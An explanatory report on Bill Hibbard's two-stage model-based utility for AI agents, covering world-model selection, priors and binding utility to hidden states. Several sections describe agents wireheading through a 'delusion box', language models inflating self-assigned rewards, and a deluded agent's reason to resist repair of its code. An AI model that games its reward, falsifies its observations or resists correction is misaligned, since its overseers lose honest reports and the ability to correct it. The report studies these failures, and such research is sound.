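# Two-stage model-based utility: learning a model of the environment first, then defining utility over it

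## What problem is the two-stage scheme meant to solve?

Two-stage model-based utility is a method for giving an artificial agent its goal. In the first stage, the agent learns a world model, a program that predicts its observations from its actions, usually by way of hidden states that the agent has to infer. In the second stage, it computes its utility, the number it tries to maximize, from what the model implies about the world. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out the scheme in 2011 and 2012. He was responding to an argument that, under fairly mild assumptions, an agent whose utility depends directly on its observations will falsify them if it can, and neglect the world.

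### Agents, histories and utility

The setting is a loop. At each time step the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns an observation. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the actions are commands to the wheels and the brush, and the observations are readings from its bump and dust sensors. The full record of actions and observations up to a given time is the history, written h. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action that promises the most utility over the future, with distant utility counting for less than near utility. Two equations express this:

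v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha), taking the best available action a

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summing over every observation o that might follow

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, and hao is ha followed by the next observation o. The first equation defines the value of a history as the current utility plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The second defines the value of an action as an average over the possible next observations, each weighted by the probability ρ that the agent gives it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets utility 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10, the most any agent can get.

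These equations don't specify what u should depend on. A designer would like it to depend on the state of the world, such as whether the floor is clean. But the agent can't observe that state directly, so the usual shortcut is to make utility depend on the agent's observations. The vacuum cleaner gets 1 whenever its dust sensor reads "clean" and 0 otherwise.

The main case is the reward-seeking agent of reinforcement learning. Each of its observations contains some ordinary information and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is the latest reward. This works as long as the reward tracks what the designer cares about. A cleaning robot can break that link by taping over its dust sensor, which earns it a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the tape is worth 10 in total, while honest cleaning that earns an average of 0.8 per step is worth 8.

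### The delusion box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI, a theoretical reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power, would find ways to control its own reward channel, according to the short online entry *Delusion Box*. Ring and Orseau (2011) later formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence.

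They split the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the actual world, and a delusion box, which every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. The box runs a small program that turns one observation into another. The agent writes this program, since each action has one part that goes to the inner environment and another that reprograms the box. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged. The tape on the dust sensor is a crude delusion box because it can show only one reading.

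For the reward-seeking agent, the argument is a comparison of two bounds. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to its environment containing a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

- If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it can set its reward to 1 at every step. If there is no box, the worst it can get is 0. So trying is worth at least p per step.
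- If the agent does without the box, it gets r̄ where the box exists and at most 1 where it does not. So abstaining is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p) per step.
- The first figure overtakes the second once p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an honest average of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects an honest average of 0.9, it will do so by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. The agent may well switch earlier, because both bounds assume that honesty earns perfect reward if there is no box and that a failed attempt at delusion earns nothing.

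The algebra is sound, but the argument depends on the premise that the agent becomes confident enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that p has risen as high as the argument needs. Hibbard, restating the argument in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has the agent bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. That seems right for an agent that tries things out freely, but less obviously right for one that settles early into a routine and never touches the box. Ring and Orseau are open about their standard of rigour, and present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs.

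Replacing the reward with a function of everything the agent has observed doesn't solve the problem. Ring and Orseau tested this on three other kinds of agent. One of them, a goal-seeking agent, gets utility 1, once, when its sequence of observations meets some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes 3 steps, and producing it by real work takes 10. The box is then worth using as soon as the agent thinks it more than 1/128 likely to exist, a far lower threshold than in the reward case.

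A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, also uses the delusion box. It needs less evidence to conclude that its world contains such a box than to learn in detail how that world behaves. It can then use the box to feed itself a sequence of observations that it is sure to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent stays out of the box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more of the environments it had thought possible, and it can learn very little about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. But Hibbard points out that its utility function is highly specialised and that the agent is still prone to other kinds of harmful side-effects, so it is not a general design for useful agents.

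Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent that feeds itself perfect scores would be harmless. They consider environments that can read and overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box needs nothing more from the world except to go on existing as the program that sets its reward to 1. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's present code is a "simpleton" program that always scores 0, they argue that its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose sole utility is preserving its own code. Their claim that this result generalises is looser, but the simplified case suggests that a deluded agent would have reason to resist attempts to repair it.

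Dewey criticised the same class of agents at the same conference, arguing in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Because this is not a human goal, he argued, advanced agents of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to people. He instead proposed agents that learn an initially unknown utility function from whatever their designers specify as evidence about it.

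### Wireheading

The common name for this behaviour is wireheading. The name comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which a rat could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogue of the rat's bar when the agent is a reward-seeker. For other agents, which have no reward signal to stimulate, he regards the box as a natural extension of the idea. This report uses "self-delusion" for the general case, in which any agent alters its own observations so that they score well, whatever the state of the world.

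A more recent version of the argument removes the uncertainty about whether a box exists. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent whose reward depends only on its observations, while the designer's intended reward depends on the hidden state. They assume that a tampering action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1, and that honest actions yield at most r, where r is below 1. An honest step therefore loses at least 1 − r immediately, and the agent cannot make up the loss later because tampering already earns the maximum at every future step. Tampering is thus optimal for any discount factor, however patient the agent is.

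They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, an external score was the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the third condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Both were roughly 0.20 when the external score was the reward. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since self-grades for summaries were about 0.55 above accuracy even when they did not affect the reward. The gap was about 0.92 when they were the reward. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so an agent can inflate its score and still do the task. Because the experiment gave the model control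 of its own reward, it provides little evidence about whether a model would look for a delusion box that nobody had pointed out.

Trained agents can also wirehead when doing so isn't optimal. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained on two tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could earn reward by relieving a simulated need, but the total reward from doing so was provably capped. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks, the agents relieved the need and left the task unsolved, and they did worse than agents without this reward signal. Ring and Orseau's argument concerns ideal agents that wirehead because it is optimal, but these agents learned to do it even though it was suboptimal, so limiting the reward looks like a weak remedy.

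### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard reasoned that because people can mostly avoid self-delusion, human motivation might suggest a way of computing utility that avoids it too. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the example of his dogs. They are out of his sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them he believes that they are resting. He cares whether they are happy and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on a mental picture of the dogs built from earlier observations, not on anything he sees at that moment. A device that showed him contented dogs all day would be useless to him, because it would cut him off from the information that keeps the picture accurate. Films don't fool him either, because he knows that they are make-believe and uses what he sees in them only to update his picture of an invented world.

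Hibbard gives a similar account of why he does not become a drug addict. His world model predicts that addiction would change his motives so that he stopped valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now. An agent that cared only about the feeling the drug produces would not have this reason to refuse.

The two-stage scheme applies this arrangement to a machine. The vacuum cleaner first learns a model that includes the dust on the floor as a hidden state. Its utility is then 1 when the model implies that the floor is clean. The model predicts that putting tape on the sensor will change the reading but not remove the dust, so the tape adds no utility. Utility still ultimately depends on the history, because the agent has no other evidence from which to build a model. But the history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, and an agent that takes its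 own actions into account can discount a reading that it produced itself. Whether this is enough to keep an agent away from the delusion box requires a separate argument, and a further difficulty arises if the agent later adopts a model that doesn't represent dust or floors.

Hibbard concedes that the scheme also requires an accurate model, but he thinks an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

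Parts of the idea go back to Hibbard (2008), *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, an essay on how society should govern minds more intelligent than human ones. The minds he describes learn a simulation model of the world, and the value that drives this learning is accurate prediction. Their main value is the long-term life satisfaction of other minds. To act on it, they must learn to recognise humans and their emotions, and keep relearning those classifications as humans change. The essay has no equations and does not discuss self-delusion, but its minds already value things they must learn to recognise. Soon after the 2011 conference, in November, Hibbard posted a version of the mathematical proposal online, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published the paper in 2012.

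Hibbard claimed novelty only for defining an agent's goal in terms of a model that the agent learns. Engineers commonly define a machine's goal in terms of a model they have programmed themselves. Hibbard gives the example of Google's self-driving car, whose model of streets, signals and pedestrians came mostly from its human designers, so they could state its goals in the same terms. When an agent learns its model, its designers have to write the utility function before the model exists, without knowing which variables the model will contain. They can't simply name the variable they care about, so they have to supply a procedure that will find it.

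## How does the agent settle on one model of its environment?

The agent has to choose a model before it can look for dust or floors in it, and many programs fit any history. Hibbard's agent picks the single most probable program given its history and plans as if that program were the world.

The candidates are finite stochastic programs, which use a limited amount of memory and sometimes make random choices. One standard kind is the Markov decision process (MDP), a table that gives the probability of each next state and output for every state and action. Another is the dynamic Bayesian network (DBN), which splits the state into separate variables and has a rule for each. In his book, Hibbard prefers programs in an ordinary programming language, without recursion or open-ended loops, so that their memory use has a fixed limit. He considers tables wasteful because a program with 20 bits of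 memory corresponds to an MDP with about a million states. A program can also state a rule once, such as "dust stays put until the brush passes over it", and apply it to every square of the floor, which a table can't do.

### The most probable program

Let P(h | q) be the probability that program q produces the observations in the history h when it receives the actions in h. Let ρ(q) be the prior probability of q, meaning the agent's belief in it before any evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of q in light of the history:

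P(q | h) = P(h | q) · ρ(q) / P(h)

The denominator is the same for every program, so it has no effect on which program comes out on top. That leaves the definition of the most probable model:

λ(h) = argmax over q of P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here "argmax over q" means the program q for which the expression is largest.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), the journal paper that set out the scheme, gives a small example of P(h | q), the probability that program q produces history h. An agent takes the actions a, a and b and observes 1, 0 and 1. The program has no hidden state, ignores the actions, and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so P(h | q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

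Hibbard's book adds a program with two hidden states, s0 and s1, which can produce the same history in two ways. It can stay in s0 until the last step, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024, or move to s1 and back before the last step, with probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total probability of the history under this program is therefore 0.224. The agent can use the same numbers to infer the hidden state. If this program is right, the chance that the world was in s1 after the first step is 0.2/0.224, or about 89 per cent.

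The two-state program fits the history 1.75 times as well as the simpler one, but it is also longer, which lowers its prior probability. In the journal paper the prior is 2^−|q|, where |q| is the length of q in bits, so each additional bit halves the prior. After three observations, the agent would choose the two-state program only if it were less than one bit longer than the simpler one, which is hardly possible for a program with a table of 16 probabilities. If it were 100 bits longer and its advantage in fit kept growing by a factor of 1.75 every three steps, it would need about 370 steps of evidence to overtake the simpler program.

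A prior over programs must add up to no more than 1. If every string of bits counts as a program, 2^−|q| adds up to infinity, because there are 2^n strings of length n and so the strings of each length contribute 1. Hibbard's later conference paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, uses 4^−|q| instead. The strings of length n then contribute 2^−n, and the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. His book goes back to 2^−|q| but requires a prefix-free language, in which no program is the beginning of another, and this also keeps the total at or below 1.

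With 4^−|q|, each extra bit of program length divides the prior by four instead of two, which can change which program the agent selects. The two-state program in the example would need about 740 steps to be selected. The steeper penalty also discourages the agent from memorising noise. A program that stores the results of t coin flips needs at least t bits, while a short program that tosses a fair coin gives those results a probability of 2^−t. Under the prior 2^−|q|, the two programs score about the same, apart from the fixed overhead of each. Under 4^−|q|, the coin-tossing program scores much higher.

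### One program or many

Marcus Hutter's AIXI keeps every deterministic program that reproduces its history instead of choosing one model. It weights each program q by 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits, and predicts with the weighted mixture. If the world is random, the randomness appears as disagreement among the programs' predictions. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an output.

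Hibbard argues that one stochastic program can represent a random environment, arguably more simply than a distribution over deterministic programs can. He also appeals to physics to justify limiting the search to finite programs, citing in his book Seth Lloyd's estimate that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information.

Other work supports him on practicality. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* describes the mixture as often intractable and even hard to approximate, so a single most probable model is commonly used instead. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, analyses this substitute as minimum description length (MDL), which selects the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. He notes that if the candidates are MDPs, the chosen model is also an MDP and remains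 tractable, whereas the mixture is a "nightmare" to work with.

Using a single program also makes it easier to define a utility function that depends on hidden states. Each program in a mixture has its own hidden states, so the agent would have to locate the dust separately in each program.

A mixture of models is still possible. Hibbard's book gives a formula for a mixture of stochastic programs, which sums P(h | q) · ρ(q) over all of them. The sum is infinite, but the agent could approximate it to any precision in finite time. Hibbard describes his choice of a single model as following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, and ignoring Epicurus' principle of keeping every explanation that fits.

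What he gives up is the ability to hedge. Suppose the history leaves two programs, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent has two plans:

| | Value if the 0.6 program is right | Value if the 0.4 program is right | Value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The single-model agent looks only at the first column and picks A, while the mixture agent picks B. The single-model agent ignores the 40 per cent chance that A is worthless, and it would still choose A if the second program predicted that A would be disastrous. The problem gets worse with more candidates. If a hundred programs are about equally probable, the most probable one may have little more than a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the agent will still plan as though it were certain.

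A single-model agent also has no reason to check its model. A mixture agent might sacrifice some utility to make an observation that would tell the two programs apart before it commits to a plan. The single-model agent predicts everything with one fixed program, so in its calculations no observation can show that the program is wrong. It may adopt a different model later, but it doesn't plan for that possibility.

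Relying on one program can also make learning much slower. Hutter illustrates this with deterministic programs ranked from simplest to most complex. If the true program is number 1,000, an agent that always trusts the simplest program that still fits its observations may be wrong once for each of the 999 programs ahead of it. An agent that takes a weighted majority vote is wrong only when programs with at least half of the remaining weight are wrong, and each error eliminates those programs. If the weights are proportional to the inverse square of a program's rank, this agent makes at most about 20 errors.

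Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove a similar result for random environments. Let w be the prior probability of the true program. The expected squared error, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture and 21/w for a single model chosen afresh at each step. For a true program of 20 bits, with w = 2^−20, these limits are about 14 for the mixture and 22 million for the single model. They are only upper limits, but Poland and Hutter show by example that a single model's error can grow in proportion to 1/w, even when every candidate is a biased coin.

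Poland and Hutter don't think the coin case matters much in practice, because the error at each step soon becomes small. They are more concerned about candidates that agree for a long time and then diverge, such as programs that each predict a run of ones will turn to zeros at a different point. The error can then stay large for a number of steps proportional to 1/w. They also point out that much of machine learning already in effect chooses a single most probable model, as when someone trains one neural network with a penalty for complexity and then uses only that network to predict.

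### Finding the program

In the journal paper, Hibbard wrote that there was no known algorithm for finding λ(h). He worried that, with infinitely many programs to choose from, chance patterns in the data could favour an odd one. He suggested searching only programs below some length, such as the length of the history, and accepting a good model instead of the best one. He compared his remark to one in the abstract of Hutter's *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), which describes extracting the right states from raw observations as an art that takes designers significant effort. Hutter argued that automating the search for a suitable MDP first required a formal criterion of suitability, which he then developed.

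In the conference paper, Hibbard proved that an exhaustive search is enough:

- Write a "table-lookup" program that simply replays the recorded observations in order, and call its length n. It produces the history with certainty, so P(h | q) = 1 and its score is 4^−n.
- The most probable program must score at least as well, so λ(h) scores 4^−n or more.
- Any program longer than n bits has a prior below 4^−n. Since P(h | q) can't exceed 1, its score is also below 4^−n.
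- The winner is therefore one of the finitely many programs of at most n bits, and the agent can find it by scoring them all.

The agent can always finish scoring a program, because the programs have finite memory. The same proof works for 2^−|q|, or for any other prior that keeps falling as programs get longer. The proof therefore answers the journal paper's remark, but only in principle.

The search would take too long for any history of realistic size. If the table-lookup program takes 100 bits, which is barely enough for 100 readings of "clean" or "dirty", there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs to score. A computer that scored a billion billion of them every second would need around 80,000 years, and each further bit would double the time. Hibbard says in his book that the method is impractical, but he values it as a theoretical framework that, unlike AIXI, is finitely computable.

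A real agent would have to use approximate learning algorithms, and many exist for MDPs and DBNs. Hibbard also proposes helping the search by adding built-in functions to the programming language for known physical, chemical, biological, economic and social processes. A program's length includes the bits needed to call such a function but not the bits that define it, so programs that use these functions become shorter and more probable. The choice of language is therefore an assumption about the world. If the designers build in a mistaken economic theory, the agent will need a lot of evidence to abandon it.

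### Whether the most probable program is the true one

One example in Hibbard's journal paper is a world small enough to check. Its state has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, v takes the previous value of r, and r takes the previous value of s. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, but this result is reversed with probability 0.01. The agent can see s and v but not r.

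The two readings normally run through a cycle of seven steps. At one point in the cycle "true, false" leads to "false, false", and at another it leads to "true, true". Two variables can't account for this, so the agent needs at least a third, hidden one. Hibbard wrote a short program to test every set of rules for s, r and v that consists of two copying rules and one logical operation. Only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The prior also helps the agent find 0.99, because 99/100 is shorter to write than the values close to it.

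Even here, Hibbard claims only that the agent is very likely to learn the right model, because the rare reversals of s might coincide with some irrelevant action, and the agent would then learn that the action affects s.

In his book, Hibbard asks more generally when λ(h) is the true model, the program that actually generated the history. An unlikely run of observations can make a false program look better. If a shorter program gives every history the same probability as the true one, the agent will never select the true program, but its predictions will be just as good. A more troublesome case is an environment that passes through some states only at the start. If unlikely observations in those states lead the agent to a false program, later evidence may never correct the error, so the probability of selecting the true program need not approach 1 as the history grows.

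Hibbard can rule out most of the false programs. For a history of any given length, the probability that a particular rival outscores the true program is at most the ratio of their priors. A rival that is 10 bits longer therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of outscoring it. By adding up these chances, he shows that for any small probability ε, there is a finite list of programs that contains the agent's choice, λ(h), except with probability below ε.

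To eliminate a rival still on the list, he needs some feature of the history whose average differs between the two programs and whose spread shrinks to zero as the history grows. The frequency of short patterns works if the environment eventually settles into a single group of states, all reachable from one another, and never leaves it. If all the candidates have this property, the most probable program and the true one will behave very similarly in the long run, because every short pattern has the same long-run frequency under both.

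That condition excludes many environments. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that can fall downstairs and break might end up in at least two groups of states, one working and one broken. Hibbard's averages also give equal weight to every sequence of actions, as if the agent acted at random, but an agent with a purpose will see only some parts of its world. He accepts that the true model of the physical universe would have so many states that any convergence towards it would be too slow to matter.

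Hutter gets a more general result by not requiring the agent to identify the true program. He assumes only that the truth is in a countable list of candidates, one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chosen model's predictions of the entire future then converge to the correct ones with probability 1. This holds even when events are irreversible, and Hutter gives the example of one inattentive second in a car. The agent may keep switching programs forever, but their predictions become indistinguishable.

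This is enough for an agent that needs only predictions. But a model-based utility depends on hidden states, and two programs can predict the same observations from different hidden states. For example, one program might track the amount of dust on each square, while another has no variable for dust and tracks the time since each square was last brushed. If dust builds up at a steady rate, both may predict the same sensor readings.

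### Running the learning stage

An agent can't rely on its current model to guide it to a better one. Hutter shows that for any fixed way of acting, the chosen model's estimate of future reward converges to the true value. But he warns that acting to maximise that estimate is often a bad idea, because the agent doesn't explore properly. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner's early model wrongly predicts that the back room is always clean, the robot never goes there and so never corrects the model.

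In the journal paper, Hibbard therefore sets aside an initial period for learning. Until time M, the agent follows a training utility function, u_T, which motivates it to run an algorithm for learning MDPs or DBNs. At time M it switches to its mature utility function, which it computes from the model. The right value of M depends on the environment. The agent can set M itself by checking how accurately its model predicts, or the designers can estimate it from experience with similar environments. In his book, Hibbard suggests delaying the switch until the estimated errors fall below a preset threshold. He expects most agents to continue learning after the switch, which raises further problems.

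Predictive accuracy is an imperfect test of whether the model is ready, because it measures how well the model does in situations that arose during training, and an agent with a different goal will soon seek out others. The training utility u_T can also lead to self-delusion, which the two-stage scheme is meant to prevent. If u_T rewards the agent for correct predictions, the agent resembles Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box. Their knowledge-seeking agent would be a safer pattern for u_T because it stays out of the box, but Hibbard leaves the choice of u_T open.

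### A first agent that only observes

Exploration by a very capable agent could itself be dangerous. In the conference paper, Hibbard describes a chicken-and-egg problem. An AI system must be powerful to learn human values accurately, but it must already know them to be safe.

His solution is to give the two stages to two different agents. The first, which he calls π6 in the paper and π_model in the book, consists only of the formula for λ(h). It has no utility function over possible futures, makes no predictions and takes no actions in the world. But it needs a history that contains actions, since a record of observations alone wouldn't show the effects of an agent's actions. Other AI systems, called surrogates, therefore act in its place. They are safe, have about human-level ability, work independently of one another, and communicate with people in speech and images.

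In his book, Hibbard assigns one surrogate to each person. He argues that because the surrogates don't communicate, none of them can build a model of human society. The first agent observes all of this for a period that its designers choose, then reports λ(h). A second agent, which does act, gets its utility function from that report. Hibbard later adds an intermediate stage, in which the designers force the second agent to take actions such as improving or protecting itself, so that it learns their effects before it is free to choose them.

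Hibbard's Proposition 2 states that the first agent will report λ(h) accurately and will take no unintended instrumental actions, meaning steps that would help it score well but that nobody wanted, such as seizing more computing power. The proof treats P(h | q) · ρ(q) as the agent's implicit utility and the report as its only action. The history is complete before the agent computes the report, so the report can't change it, and a false report can't raise the agent's score. The agent also makes no predictions, so it can't choose a report for its consequences. Hibbard says the result may seem obvious but is worth proving because unintended behaviour is subtle.

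The proof works for the agent as defined, but it rules out only a motive. The report will still affect the world, because people will use it to build a second, powerful agent. "Accurately" means that the report matches λ(h), so if λ(h) is wrong about the world, the second agent starts out with the same error.

An accurate report could be dangerous too. Hibbard opens his book with an imagined corporation, Omniscience, that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. Its central AI combines what it learns about each customer into a model of society, which it can use to predict which ideas will spread and to work out how to promote policies that favour the company. The first agent's report would be a similar model, containing simulations of individual people and their values, and whoever held it could use it to manipulate those people. Hibbard's claim in the book that this agent "cannot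 pose any danger to humans" is therefore too strong.

The design also assumes that human-level AI surrogates are available and safe enough to talk to everyone, so a good part of the safety problem has to be solved before it can start. Because the surrogates act separately, the history contains no example of a single system acting on many people at once, which the second agent will be able to do. Its model will have to extrapolate to actions that nobody has tried, and because the agent has only one model, it will not allow for the possibility that the extrapolation is wrong.

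## How is utility computed from a model that did not exist when the agent was designed?

After the learning stage, the agent has a program that predicts its observations and can work out how probable each hidden state is. It still needs a rule for scoring those states, and its designers had to write that rule before anyone knew what the states would be. Hibbard splits the problem into a formula, which averages the scores over the hidden states that are consistent with the evidence, and a much harder matching step, which works out which parts of the program the scores apply to.

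### The utility formula

Hibbard defines the utility of a history h as a weighted average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summing over every possible z

Here q is the agent's world model, the most probable program λ(h), and z is one possible history of q's hidden states, a complete account of what might have happened in the world while the agent acted and observed. The score u_q(h, z), between 0 and 1, is the utility of the agent's history h if z is what happened. P(z | h, q) is the probability that z happened, given h and assuming that q is right.

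The agent calculates the probability of z as in the earlier example of the two-state program. It computes the probability that q, given the agent's actions, passes through the states in z and produces the recorded observations, then divides by the sum of these probabilities over every possible z.

In the robot vacuum cleaner example, a single hidden variable is true when the floor is clean. The numbers here are illustrative. The robot's model gives the floor a 0.5 probability of being clean at the start. Brushing a dirty floor cleans it with probability 0.8. The dust sensor reads "clean" with probability 0.9 over a clean floor and 0.2 over a dirty one, but it always reads "clean" when covered with tape. The score u_q is 1 if the floor ends up clean and 0 otherwise.

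Suppose the robot brushes and the sensor then reads "clean". The floor may have been clean all along (probability 0.5), dirty until the brush cleaned it (0.4), or dirty throughout (0.1). Multiplying each of these by the chance of a "clean" reading gives 0.45, 0.36 and 0.02, or 0.83 in total. The hidden histories that end with a clean floor account for 0.81 of this, so the utility is 0.81/0.83, or about 0.98. The same calculation works for other actions and readings:

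| Action | Reading | Weight for a clean floor | Weight for a dirty floor | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | clean | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Brush | dirty | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Wait | clean | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Tape the sensor | clean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A utility that depended only on the reading would be the same in the three rows that share a reading. The model-based utility runs from 0.50 to 0.98 across them because it also depends on what the robot did. A "dirty" reading after brushing even scores slightly more than a "clean" one from a taped sensor. When the robot plans, it averages over the readings it might get, which makes brushing worth 0.9 and both waiting and taping worth 0.5. Taping is no better than waiting, and it is no worse here because the robot has no later decision that would need a working sensor.

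Hibbard points out that actions enter the calculation in three places. They affect the probabilities P(z | h, q), as in the table. They can also affect the score directly, because u_q takes the whole history as an input, so the designers could lower it for brushing at night. Finally, the agent needs actions to learn the model.

In Hibbard's small test world, for example, the agent can overwrite both of its readings with values of its own. When the agent stops, the seven-step cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the interference. The cycle must therefore have continued in something other than the readings, so the model needs variables separate from what the agent observes. An agent that never overwrote its readings would not have this evidence.

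With one true-or-false variable, the number of possible hidden histories doubles at every step, reaching more than a million after 20 steps. But the sum often needs far fewer terms. If the score depends on one such variable at one moment, two terms are enough, one for all the histories in which the variable is true and one for the rest, as in the example. For harder cases, Hibbard suggests estimating the sum from a random sample.

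### Binding

The formula takes u_q as given. What the designers write is a procedure that will take whatever model the agent learns and turn it into a utility function. Hibbard's book puts this as

u(h) = proc(λ(h_m))(h)

where h_m is the history from which the agent learned its model, h is any continuation of it, and proc is the designers' procedure.

The central step is binding, which matches a description in the utility function to a structure in the learned model. The descriptions can take almost any form. Hibbard mentions text, images, sounds, animations, tables of numbers and mathematical descriptions. The designers might identify a person by name, address, physical description and photographs. Other descriptions might identify a person's health or wealth, a company's debts, the rate of inflation, or the concentration of a pollutant. In Hibbard's standard example, utility is 1 when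 John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model.

In the test world, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the value of "the environment variable that is not observed". The only variable in the learned model that fits this description is r. A second example uses the description "the environment variable that is observed". Both are easy to match because a short program can check which variables feed the agent's sensors. "John Smith's health" is harder to match because it depends on what the variable means, and nothing in the structure of a program marks a variable as a person's health.

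The 2012 journal paper does not give a method for descriptions of that kind. Hibbard says he won't discuss how the matching works and will assume that the utility function includes algorithms for it. He also proves that a computer can calculate the utility in finite time, but the proof assumes a matching algorithm that always finishes, whether or not it finds a match. The proof therefore shows that binding would not make the utility uncomputable, but it doesn't show that any algorithm can do the binding.

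He refers readers to the large literature on recognising people and objects, but I think this covers only part of what the scheme needs. A face-recognition system takes a picture and returns a name. Binding has to start with the name and find the matching part of a program that nobody wrote and whose variables have no labels. If one ran the program to generate the pictures a camera would record, and gave those to the recognition system, it would find the states of the model in which a camera would show somebody who looks like John Smith. The scheme was meant to avoid judging the world by how it looks.

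### How much the designers have to know

Any description relies on the assumption that the world contains something that fits it. Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designers know at the start.

If an agent's designers know the environment completely, as with chess, they can program the model by hand and define the utility in its terms, so no binding is necessary.

If the designers know something about the environment, but it is too complex and changeable to program in full, they can describe the parts they know and leave the agent to find them. Hibbard considers the physical world such an environment. He thinks people are in the same position, since they learn a model of the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

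He says a model-based utility is impossible if the designers know nothing about the environment. They could still write a description, such as "the variable that changes most often", and an algorithm might well find a match, but they would have no reason to think the match was something they cared about. A description can express what the designers want only if they know of something in the world that they want.

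Hibbard argues that other kinds of agent are no better off, because their designers also need to know something about the environment. The designers of a reward-seeking agent assume that rewards from the environment will accurately indicate what the agent ought to do, which requires knowing a great deal about the environment. A goal-seeking agent needs a condition on its observations, and its designers can't choose a sensible one for a world they know nothing about. This seems right, but a reward-seeking agent has the practical advantage that its utility is defined from the first step in any environment that sends it a number, while a model-based agent's utility isn't defined until the binding succeeds.

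### Correct, missing and wrong matches

When the binding is correct, the agent's utility depends on what the designers had in mind, to the extent that the model represents it accurately.

Sometimes the algorithm finds nothing in the model that fits the description. In the test world this would happen if the agent could observe every variable. Hibbard says that the agent may then fail, or may keep learning in case a better model contains a match. He doesn't say what failing would involve. If the designers count an unmatched description as false, every future scores 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. A description may also fit several variables, which Hibbard treats as a failed match too. Both failures can be detected because the algorithm returns either no candidates or more than one, so the designers can have the agent stop and ask for help.

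A wrong match that nobody notices is worse. Suppose the designers describe John Smith's health with photographs and a diary of his good and bad years. He rarely saw a doctor in the good years, and the algorithm picks a variable that is true on days without a medical appointment. While the agent only observes, the variable seems fine, because it is true when he is well and often false when he is ill. Once the agent can act, it can raise its utility by cancelling his appointments.

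More observation will not correct the mistake, because the agent's predictions don't depend on the link between the description and the variable. The model may be perfectly accurate about both his health and his appointments while that link is wrong. An error in the model itself would eventually lead to wrong predictions, and the agent could replace the model with a better one, but someone outside the agent has to spot an error in the link.

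A stricter standard for a match lets fewer wrong matches through but leaves more descriptions unmatched, so adjusting the standard doesn't remove the difficulty.

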